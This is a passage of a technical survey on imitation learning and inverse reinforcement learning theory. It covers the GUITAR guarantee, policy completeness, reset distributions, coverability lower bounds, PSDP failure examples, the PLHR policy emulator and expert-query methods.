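The error can be zero even though Π lacks the expert. In the robot example, this happens under the true reward when π is the inside policy, because stepping in is then one of the best actions everywhere on the edge and Π contains a policy that always does it. But if R also contains the reward of 1/3 for each step that ends on the edge, the best action under that reward is *straight*. The closest policy in Π is the wobbling policy, which goes straight with probability 0.9, so the error for that reward is 1/3 − 0.3, or 1/30. A larger R can therefore increase ε_Π even when the error under the true reward is zero.

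### The guarantee

Suppose the learner has unlimited demonstrations, runs n rounds and returns the average of the resulting policies, π̄. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues proved that

J(π_E) − J(π̄) ≤ H·ε_Π + H²·ε + H·√(log|R|/n),

up to a constant in the last term. The first term comes from the rigidity of Π, and no amount of training removes it. The second comes from imperfect optimisation in PSDP, where ε is the accuracy of the search. The third is the regret of the reward update, which shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

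The proof uses the performance difference lemma in the opposite direction from AggreVaTe, so the average is over the expert's states and uses the learner's values. For any policy π and reward r,

J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) = sum over h of the average of A_r^π(s, π_E(s)),

where s is drawn from the states the expert visits at step h. The wobbling policy again provides a check. On the edge, going straight has an advantage over wobbling of 0.090 at step one, 0.063 at step two and 0.033 at step three. These add up to 0.187, the same gap as before.

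The rest of the argument bounds each term in this sum:

1. The expert's action cannot have a larger advantage than the best action in that state.
2. By the definition of ε_Π, the average advantage of the best actions is at most ε_Π more than some policy in Π could achieve.
3. PSDP chose its policy for that step by searching Π for exactly this kind of improvement, so no policy in Π can improve on it by more than Hε.

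Each step therefore contributes at most ε_Π + Hε on average, so H steps contribute at most H·ε_Π + H²·ε. This bound holds for the reward chosen in each round. The bound for the true reward is larger by the regret.

If Π contains the expert, the first two parts of the proof are unnecessary, because the expert is one of the policies PSDP searched over. The term H·ε_Π then disappears even if Π is far from complete, so the new condition is needed only under misspecification.

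### How small the completeness error must be

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call the class approximately complete if ε_Π is bounded by a constant as H grows, and conclude that GUITAR avoids quadratic compounding. But their rewards go up to 1 per step, so no policy can fall short of the expert by more than H. If ε_Π is 1, the first term alone is H, and the guarantee is no tighter than this trivial limit. The second term alone also makes the guarantee trivial at ε = 1/H, the value they suggest for making that term linear in the horizon.

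The guarantee is useful only if each term is a small fraction of H. Suppose we want the learner to lose at most a quarter of the maximum reward. We could allow ε_Π = 1/8, set ε to 1/(16H), and run enough rounds for the regret term to fall to H/16. With 1,000 candidate rewards, that takes about 1,800 rounds, each including a complete run of PSDP.

An ε_Π of 1/8 is demanding if each mistake loses a lot of reward. On a 51-step path where any mistake forfeits all the remaining reward, a mistake loses 26 steps' reward on average. The best policy in Π could then make a mistake in only about one in 200 of the expert's states. This has to hold for every reward in R and every policy the learner might be trying to improve, not just for the true reward and the final policy.

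### The completeness error on the hard family

The hard family is a test case for the condition. Suppose the expert is the leftward one, who plays 0 whenever two actions are tied, and Π is the full class of 2^(H−1) policies. At each of the first H − 1 steps, the expert can be in only one state, and Π contains policies that take either action in that state. Some policy therefore takes the best action at all of these steps, so the error at these steps is zero.

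At the last step the expert is in a random labelled state. The best action earns 1, but every policy in Π plays 0 and earns about 1/2. The error under the true reward is therefore about 1/2 at the last step and zero before it. Averaged over the episode, as in the definition, it is

1/2 × 1/H = 1/(2H).

With H = 51, this is less than 0.01. Including the other rewards in R can at most double it, because the reward for a single step is at most 1. The hard family is therefore very nearly policy complete by the definition above.

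This is consistent with the lower bound. The first term of the guarantee is H × 1/(2H) = 1/2 under the true reward, and the total reward in these MDPs is only 1. The guarantee therefore allows a loss of half the expert's value, while the lower bound concerns learners that lose at most a quarter. PSDP does lose about half when H is large if we run it with the true reward and this expert's states. It has no basis for choosing one path through the tree over another, so it almost always ends in a random labelled state and plays 0. An ε_Π that stays bounded as H grows therefore does not rule out exponentially hard problems, because it limits the loss only relative to a scale on which the total reward can reach H.

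The direct expert, by contrast, walks to the special leaf s_b, and the error under the true reward is then zero at every step. PSDP starts at s_b, learns the rewarded action, and works back up the tree to recover all of b. So MDPs with the same policy class and the same Q-values for the expert can be easy or hard for PSDP, depending on which states the expert visits.

### Which states to reset to

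Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe two ways expert states can mislead a learner that cannot copy the expert. First, the learner may be unable to reach those states. For example, a humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never manage to get there. Second, the learner may reach a state but be unable to continue as the expert does. A robot arm with no sense of touch, for instance, might bring a peg close to a hole but be unable to insert it.

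PSDP deals with part of this problem because it evaluates each action by what the learner's own policies would achieve afterwards. In the two-road example, AggreVaTe chose the short road, which no policy in Π can drive safely. If PSDP starts at the junction, it assigns the short road a value of almost zero for the learner and chooses the long one, which has a value of 0.8.

But this works only because every policy in the example can drive the long road. Suppose that road has a bend that some policies in Π take safely and others do not. The expert never goes there, so no training episode starts there, and nothing in training leads PSDP to choose a policy that takes the bend safely. If it chooses an unsafe one, both roads appear to have no value from the junction. Starting some episodes on the long road would solve the problem.

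The best reset distribution would therefore cover the states visited by the best policy the learner can play. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call this policy π* and define it as the policy in Π with the smallest worst-case gap, which need not be the best policy under the true reward. On the hard family with the leftward expert and a broad R, π* always plays 0, so resetting the learner to states that π* visits would not lead it to s_b. Resets to the states π_b visits would reveal the path if the learner also had the true reward.

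### What offline data adds

The learner does not know π*, so Espinosa-Dice and colleagues suggest approximating the states π* visits with offline data, such as recordings of the same robot performing the task badly or just moving around. GUITAR adds these states to the reset distribution but not to the reward update, because otherwise the learned reward might encourage poor behaviour.

Their analysis measures the quality of the offline data by a coverage coefficient, C_B. This is the largest ratio, over all states, between how often π* visits a state and how often the policy that produced the data does. It is 1 if the two policies visit every state equally often and infinite if the data miss some state that π* visits. With N state-action pairs from the expert and M from the other policy, the part of the bound that depends on Π is H·ε_Π times the smaller of

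1 + √(C₀/N) and C_B · (1 + √(C₀/(N + M))),

where C₀ = 2 log(|Π||R|/δ). Offline data improve the bound when the second quantity is smaller. (Espinosa Dice and colleagues print this inequality the other way round in their workshop paper, but data cannot help by making the bound larger.)

The condition is strict. With 2^50 policies, 1,000 rewards, 100 expert pairs and δ = 0.1, C_B has to be below 1.94 even if offline data are unlimited. If the offline policy has a 2% chance at each step of permanently leaving π*'s path, it reaches the last of 51 states 36% as often as π* does. C_B is then about 2.7, so the data do not improve the bound. With 10,000 expert pairs instead of 100, C_B has to be below 1.09.

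The analysis also leaves out much of what makes offline data attractive. Both quantities multiply the same ε_Π, so the comparison captures only a reduction in sampling error, not the benefit of training in states the expert never visited. To replace the expert's states with those of π*, the proof adds a term for the distance between the two policies' state distributions. This term appears with or without offline data, and it is large when the learner has to visit very different states from the expert. The result therefore compares two upper bounds that may both be uninformative.

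The finite-sample proof also has a gap. The proof bounds the largest advantage in each expert state by ε_Π on the grounds that the average over those states is at most ε_Π, but the value in a single state can exceed the average. The safe bound is H, which would make the sampling error much larger. The earlier guarantee for unlimited demonstrations does not use this step.

### Experiments with mazes and altered robots

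Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots. They compared three IRL methods that differ only in where training episodes start. Moment matching starts them at the beginning of the task, FILTER starts them in expert states, and GUITAR starts them in states from offline data. They also trained two policies by behavioral cloning, one on the expert's data and one on the expert and offline data together. The IRL methods used standard deep RL algorithms instead of PSDP, so the experiments test the choice of reset states rather than the guarantee.

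| Test | What stops the learner from copying the expert | Source of GUITAR's reset states | Seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze with a barrier | A barrier closes the expert's corridor | A policy trained in the learner's maze | 10 | GUITAR was the only IRL method to solve the maze |
| Ant maze with a time limit | Episodes end after 50 steps, before the second half of the maze | The expert's policy, stopped at the time limit | 5 | GUITAR learned faster than FILTER, by a smaller margin |
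| Altered ant and humanoid bodies | Different joint ranges and body-part sizes | A policy trained on the altered body | 5 | GUITAR learned faster than moment matching; FILTER could not run |

In the barrier test, the expert goes round the top of a U-shaped maze and the learner has to go round the bottom, so their routes share only the start and the goal. The expert can earn a reward of 1, but the learner can earn at most 0.9. To make the comparison with the expert meaningful, the researchers let the learned reward depend only on the ant's horizontal position, so that it measured progress towards the goal without penalising the different route. This gave all the IRL methods useful knowledge about the task. It also shows that the choice of reward class R matters, since a reward that depended on the ant's full position might have penalised the only route available to the learner.

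The changes to the bodies included making the humanoid's right thigh 50% larger and shifting its left knee's range from [−160°, −2°] to [−100°, 50°]. FILTER could not run because putting the learner into the expert's states would have meant deforming its body. Cloning did poorly in all the misspecified tests.

These conditions favour GUITAR. In all three tests, the offline data came from π*, the optimal realizable policy, or a policy very close to it. In the barrier and altered-body tests, the data was 100,000 state-action pairs from a policy that had already learned the task under the learner's own constraints, and anyone who had that policy could use it directly. The comparison also leaves out a policy cloned from the offline data alone, which would show whether the IRL stage added anything. The results do support the narrower claim that, for a given IRL method, it is better to start in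 states the learner can reach.

An appendix reports tests with suboptimal data, but the learner had the expert's normal body, so this kind of misspecification was absent. In each task, the learner had less than one full episode of demonstrations: 50 state-action pairs for the ant, 100 for the humanoid and 600 for a one-legged hopper. The offline data came from the expert's policy with random actions mixed in, 25% of the time for the ant and 5% for the other two. The learner could not be reset to arbitrary states, so it began some episodes by running a policy cloned from the available data. Over five seeds, IRL improved when the cloned policy was good. For the humanoid, the cloned policy was poor and the altered starting states had no visible benefit. No test combined suboptimal offline data with a learner that could not copy the expert, although this combination motivates the method.

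Another appendix suggests that covering all of π*'s states is unnecessary. Over ten seeds in the large ant mazes, starting from states in recorded episodes under 500 steps worked as well as starting from states in all the episodes. Starting from states in the longer episodes failed. The shorter episodes contained more states near the goals, which may have made the reward easier to find, but the theory does not explain why one subset works and the other does not.

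### Recovering from mistakes

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not account for whether a policy can recover from its mistakes. Recovery affects the guarantee only through ε_Π. Suppose a path has 100 steps, with a reward of 1 for each step the learner stays on it, and every policy in Π slips off with probability 0.001 at each step. If the learner can climb straight back, it loses about one step's reward per slip, so ε_Π under the true reward is about 0.001 and the bound on the total loss is 0.1 out of 100. If it falls into a ditch it can't leave, it loses about 50 steps' reward per slip on average, so ε_Π is about 0.05 and the bound is 5.

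The slip rate is the same in both cases, but with the ditch, ε_Π grows in proportion to H, so H·ε_Π grows in proportion to H². Quadratic compounding can therefore still occur, and assuming that ε_Π stays bounded only excludes the cases in which it does.

The definition also considers only the expert's states. Even if the learner could climb out of the ditch with practice, PSDP with expert resets would never start an episode there, and ε_Π would not show whether Π contains a policy that can climb out. DAgger's measure of recoverability, which Swamy and colleagues formalised in 2021, suits a learner that can act like the expert. An expert's ability to steer out of a skid does not make skidding safer for a learner who cannot, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues leave open how to measure recovery in that case.

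## Where resets fail and what other structure helps

GUITAR's guarantee needs a policy class that is nearly complete for every reward in R, which is a strong requirement for a neural network. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari ask whether better access to the environment can make up for an incomplete class. Their learner has no expert but sees the true rewards, and it must find a policy whose value is within ε of the best in Π. The paper does not discuss IRL, but an IRL learner faces the same kind of problem in each policy update, with the current reward in place of the true one.

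### Concentrability and coverability

The concentrability of a reset distribution μ measures how well it covers the states that policies in Π visit. It is

largest value of d_h^π(s) / μ_h(s), over all π in Π, steps h and states s,

where d_h^π(s) is the probability that π is in state s at step h, and μ_h(s) is the probability that a reset to step h starts there. GUITAR's coverage coefficient is a similar ratio for a single policy.

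The coverability of an MDP is the smallest concentrability that any reset distribution could achieve, whether or not the learner knows that distribution. To calculate it, we find the highest probability with which any policy in Π visits each state at a given step, then add these probabilities across states. The coverability is the largest such sum at any step.

For the robot beside the ditch, the wobbling policy is on the edge at step two with probability 0.9 and in the ditch with probability 0.1, while the inside policy is always on the inner side. These three probabilities sum to 2. Resetting to the edge 45% of the time, the inner side 50% and the ditch 5% gives a concentrability of 2 at that step. Resetting to the expert's states gives infinite concentrability because the expert never visits the inner side.

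In the hard family with the full policy class, for each of the 2^(H−2) leaves, some policy reaches it with certainty, so the coverability is at least 2^(H−2) and no reset distribution can cover all the leaves well. One might hope that learning becomes easy when coverability is small.

### When good resets exist but the learner does not have them

Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that small coverability is not enough. For every H, there is a class Π of 2^H policies and a family of MDPs with two actions and coverability 2 in which a learner needs 2^Ω(H) calls to a generative model to come within 1/8 of the best value. This holds even though Π is policy complete in all of these MDPs.

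The construction is a combination lock like those in the lower bound for online learning, but the learner sees only images of the states. A single secret string gives the right action for each step, and the only reward is 1 for the right action in the last good state. Each step after the first has 2^(2H) possible images, of which a random 2^H show the good state and the rest show the bad state. Π contains the open-loop policies.

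With H = 30, an image that the learner picks for a simulator call has about a one-in-a-billion chance of showing a good state. If the learner starts at the beginning instead, only one of about a billion action strings earns the reward. The learner almost never sees the same image twice, so it cannot learn which images show good states. Policy completeness holds because the secret action at each step is a best action in every state at that step, but this does not help the learner identify it.

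A good reset distribution would make the lock easy to solve. Suppose half the resets to each step put the learner in the good state. At the last step, the right action earns the reward half the time and the wrong one never does. The learner can find the right action, move back one step and repeat. With ten episodes for each action at each of the 30 steps, it needs 600 episodes and has about a 3% chance of making a mistake.

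The result also separates policy-based learning from value-based learning. As Krishnamurthy and colleagues note, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin showed in 2024 that small coverability is enough if the learner has a local simulator and a class of candidate functions that contains the optimal Q-function. A local simulator can return only to states the learner has already seen. The lock does not contradict this because a class that covered every way of assigning images to states would be too large, as with the labellings in the hard family.

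### When resets reveal nothing

Even with a good reset distribution, learning can take 2^Ω(H) episodes if Π is not policy complete. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this for an accuracy of 1/16. They state the theorem with a concentrability of 6, although their construction achieves 4.

The construction adds a distractor state to each step of the lock after the first. The learner can never reach it from the true start, but a quarter of the resets begin there, a quarter in the good state and half in the bad state. The right actions lead from one distractor state to the next, just as they do for good states. But at the last step, the distractor state rewards the wrong action instead of the right one. The bad state gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the learner does.

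| Learner's actions after a reset | Average reward from a good state | From a distractor state | From a bad state | Average over resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All match the secret string | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only the last one is wrong | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| An earlier one is wrong | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every open-loop policy earns 1/2 on average after a reset, so the rewards do not help the learner find the string. Choosing actions according to the image barely helps either, because the images rarely repeat. The learner has to start at the beginning and guess the string.

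In this literature, Π is realizable only if it contains a policy that is optimal in every state. Here it does not, because an optimal policy would have to play different actions in the good and distractor states at the last step, which no open-loop policy can do. As in the hard family, Π still contains an excellent policy that the learner cannot find. That policy plays the secret string and earns 1, the highest possible value, from the true start.

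Both theorems are about proper deterministic algorithms. A deterministic learner makes no random choices of its own. This restriction matters little, because the proofs average over a random choice of MDP and a randomised learner is a mixture of deterministic ones. A proper learner must return a policy from Π. The proofs rely on this in the step that checks whether the returned policy matches the secret string. The lower bound on the hard family is stronger in this respect, because it also holds for learners that can return any policy.

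### What this means for the policy update

An optimal expert in the distractor lock plays the secret string from the start, so a single demonstration reveals it, and the theorem does not prevent IRL with that expert. But if we add a third action at the first step that earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the expert takes it and no policy in Π does. The demonstrations then contain no information about the string, and the policy update has to find it by search. Therefore, no policy update that uses only covering resets can work for every incomplete class and every reward with polynomially many episodes.

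This is consistent with the success of expert resets when Π contains the expert, because those resets exactly match the distribution of states that a policy in Π visits, rather than merely covering those states. If resets match the state distribution of some policy π in Π, the earlier argument for a class that contains the expert applies with π in the expert's place, and PSDP does nearly as well as π. This requires neither policy completeness nor an optimal policy in Π.

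If the resets also include other states, PSDP can choose a policy that does worse on π's states because it does better on the others. Policy completeness prevents this because one policy in Π is then best in every state. In the distractor lock, resets to good states alone would reveal the string, starting from its last bit. Adding states to the reset distribution, as GUITAR does with offline data, can therefore hurt as well as help when Π is incomplete.

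### How PSDP picks the wrong policy

Such an exchange can happen in two steps, even if Π contains a policy that is optimal in every state. The following example is from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, with slightly simpler numbers. Π contains the four open-loop policies with two actions. Without a reset, every episode starts in state A, but three quarters of the resets to step one begin in state B, which is otherwise unreachable.

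| State at step one | Action | State at step two | Average reward for 0 at step two | Average reward for 1 at step two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Y | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | X | 1 − γ | 1 |
| B | 0 | P | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | Q | 0 | 1 |

The policy that always plays 1 is optimal in every state. Resets to step two begin in X or Y with equal probability. The concentrability is 4, because A receives only a quarter of the resets to step one. P and Q receive no resets, which the definition allows because no policy can reach them from A.

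PSDP begins with step two. On average, action 1 earns 1/2 and action 0 earns (1 − γ)/2. If γ is 0.001, the difference is 0.0005, and PSDP needs millions of episodes to detect it reliably. With fewer, it picks action 0 about half the time, and this small mistake makes Q worthless.

At step one, with action 0 to follow, playing 0 earns 0 from A and 1 from B, an average of 3/4. Playing 1 earns 1 − γ from A and 0 from B, an average of about 1/4. PSDP therefore picks 0. From the true start, its policy goes from A to Y and earns 0, while the optimal policy earns 1. Because γ can be as small as we like, PSDP can make this error with any fixed number of episodes.

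The unreachable state B makes the example somewhat artificial. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore also study admissible resets, for which the distribution at each step matches the states that some mixture of policies in Π visits. If Π contains the optimal policy, PSDP's loss is then at most of order

H · (1 + C_conc)^H · ε_stat,

where ε_stat is the search error at one step. More data now reduces the loss, but a small error at a late step can still distort the choice at the step before, and the damage can multiply all the way back. With C_conc = 4 and H = 10, the factor is about 98 million. Reducing the loss to 0.1 would take on the order of 10^18 episodes per step, since ε_stat shrinks only with the square root of their number.

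They also constructed an MDP in which PSDP's loss grows exponentially in H if the search at each step returns the worst policy its error allows. That MDP has only about H² states, so a tabular learner could solve it with polynomially many samples. The exponential loss comes from the way PSDP works backwards. Conservative Policy Iteration, a related algorithm, fails on the same examples.

### When Π contains the optimal policy

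These results left open whether another algorithm could learn efficiently from covering resets when Π contains the optimal policy but is not complete. Li listed the question as unresolved in an August 2025 thesis. A year later, Li showed that the answer is no in general, obtaining the results with GPT 5.6 Pro. A proper deterministic learner needs 2^Ω(H) episodes to come within 1/8 of the optimal value, even if the resets cover the states of every policy, inside or outside Π, with concentrability at most 4.

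The proof uses another lock with images. In the first half of the episode, resets are split equally among four hidden states. The construction balances these states so that a learner who plays any wrong action before the last step gets a reward of 1/2 or 0 with equal probability. The rewards change only if every action from the reset to the second-to-last step is right. These actions include about H/2 secret ones in the second half. Resets there do not reveal them, so the learner cannot find them one at a time. Resets to the states that the optimal policy visits would again make the problem easy.

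Li also studied a stronger coverage condition, pushforward concentrability. This is the largest ratio between the probability of reaching a state with one action, from any state at the step before, and the probability that a reset begins there. If this number, C_push, is bounded and Π contains the optimal policy, the number of episodes is exponential in √H instead of H. The algorithm, BlockPSDP, learns √H steps at a time. Within each block, it tries random actions and uses importance sampling, so errors can multiply only between blocks. It needs on the order of

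(A · C_push)^(2√H) · H^(3/2) · log(H|Π|/δ)/ε²

episodes. Li proved that some exponential dependence on √H is unavoidable. With two actions and C_push = 8, the bound improves on plain importance sampling only from about 80 steps, if we ignore constants.

### PLHR and the policy emulator

A local simulator would make the distractor lock easy. The learner could return to the same image at the last step and try both actions several times. In bad states, the rewards would vary between tries. In good and distractor states, one action would always earn 1 and the other 0, and the learner could tell the two kinds of state apart by which action earned 1. The learner could then work back through earlier images by checking which kind of image each action led to.

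Krishnamurthy and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, PLHR (Policy Learning for Hybrid Resets), for block MDPs, where each image belongs to one of a small number of hidden states. "Hybrid" means the learner has both a reset distribution and a local simulator. PLHR does not require the expert, an optimal policy, policy completeness, or information about which hidden states the images might belong to.

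PLHR builds a policy emulator, a small MDP in which every policy in Π has nearly the same value as in the real one. The emulator does not have to reproduce the real transitions, which would take too many samples. It works back from the last step:

1. **Choosing states.** The learner draws a limited number of images from the reset distribution. These become the emulator's states, and the learner estimates their rewards by trying each action repeatedly.
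2. **Choosing tests.** For each pair of images at the next step, it finds the policy whose value differs most between them in the emulator so far.
3. **Matching images.** It takes an action from an emulator image and gets a new image. It runs the test policies from there and looks for emulator images with similar results. Over many such trials, it estimates which emulator images the action should lead to.
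4. **Checking.** It compares the emulator's predictions for new test policies with real episodes. If they disagree, it finds a faulty transition, corrects it and resumes from that step.

Once the emulator is complete, the learner can evaluate every policy in Π inside it without further samples. The sampled trees described earlier also allow this, but they can need exponentially many states. PLHR avoids this by merging images from which the test policies earn similar rewards. It must also check that policies choose actions in similar proportions on the merged images, since a policy can respond differently to two images of the same hidden state.

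With S hidden states, the number of samples is of order

C_push⁴ · S²⁴ · A³⁰ · H³⁹/ε¹⁸,

up to logarithmic factors, including those in |Π|. This is polynomial, so hybrid resets achieve what neither a simulator nor resets can achieve alone. As a guide to practice, it is useless. With H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the factors H³⁹ and 1/ε¹⁸ alone give 10^57, while importance sampling with two actions needs about 100,000 episodes times log|Π|.

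PLHR could carry out the policy update in IRL for a suitable block MDP, but it matches images by the rewards that follow, so it would have to rebuild the emulator when the reward changed. It does not help with the hard family, because an action there can lead to a particular leaf with certainty, which makes C_push at least 2^(H−2). Krishnamurthy and colleagues leave open whether the method extends beyond block MDPs.

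### A few expert queries with linear values

A different kind of structure helps if the learner can also ask an expert for actions. *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022) assumes that the optimal value of each state is a linear function of d known features. Under this assumption alone, a learner can still need exponentially many samples. With an optimal expert and a simulator that can return to earlier states, about d action queries (up to logarithmic factors) and polynomially many simulator calls are enough.

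The idea is easiest to see without noise. In any state, the expert's action satisfies

value of the state = reward + average value of the next state.

The simulator supplies the reward and the average features of the next state, so each answer from the expert gives one linear equation for the d unknown weights. The learner chooses weights that satisfy all the equations so far and predict the highest possible value at the start. In each state, it then uses the simulator to look for an action whose equation holds under these weights, and takes that action. If there is none, it asks the expert.

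The expert's answer then contradicts the current weights, so the new equation cannot follow from the old ones. This can happen at most d times. Once the learner no longer needs to ask, its actions earn exactly the value it predicted at the start. The true weights also satisfied every equation, so this prediction was at least as high as the optimal value.

The same reasoning applies to the hard family, where the optimal value is 0 in the dead end and 1 in every other state, so one known feature is enough to represent it. A learner that can use a simulator while acting can walk to any ordinary leaf, try both actions in the labelled state it lands on and take the one that earns 1. The lower bound still holds, because it requires a finished policy that makes no further queries. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from having to memorise the labels in advance, which a robot could avoid if it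 could test each move in an accurate simulator before making it.

This method can fail in IRL because the learner can't see the true reward. The expert may be optimal for the true reward but not for the reward the learner is using in a given round, and then the expert's answers no longer give valid equations.

### Assumptions and what they buy

The table groups the main assumptions by what they constrain. When the learner has no expert, the guarantees assume it observes the rewards, so in IRL they apply to a single policy update.

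| What it constrains | Assumption | What else the learner needs | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy class | Π contains the expert | Demonstrations, or expert queries and the environment | Demonstrations or queries that grow only with log\|Π\| and, for some methods, a power of H |
| Policy class | Small spanning capacity | A generative model | Agnostic learning with about C(Π) samples, up to factors of H and log\|Π\| |
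| Policy class | Small spanning capacity and a sunflower with small K and D | Ordinary episodes | Agnostic learning with polynomially many episodes (POPLER) |
| Policy class | Policy completeness | Resets with small concentrability | A nearly optimal policy after polynomially many episodes (PSDP) |
| Policy class | Π contains the optimal policy | Resets with small concentrability | No polynomial guarantee; exponential in √H if C_push is also small |
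| MDP | Few states | Ordinary episodes | Polynomially many episodes, whatever Π is |
| MDP | Few hidden states (block MDP) | Resets with small C_push and a local simulator | Agnostic learning with polynomially many samples (PLHR) |
| MDP | Small coverability, with the optimal Q-function in a known class | A local simulator | Samples polynomial in the logarithm of the class size |
| MDP | Every policy's Q-values are linear in known features | Demonstrations | A value close to the expert's, even if Π lacks the expert |
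| Expert | The expert's Q-function is in a known class | Action queries and the environment | Queries polynomial in H and the logarithm of the class size (OVI) |
| Expert | The expert is optimal, with state values linear in d features | Action queries and a local simulator | About d expert queries |
| Access | Resets with small concentrability | Nothing more | No polynomial guarantee |
| Access | Resets that exactly follow the states of a good policy in Π | Nothing more | A policy nearly as good as that one after polynomially many episodes (PSDP) |
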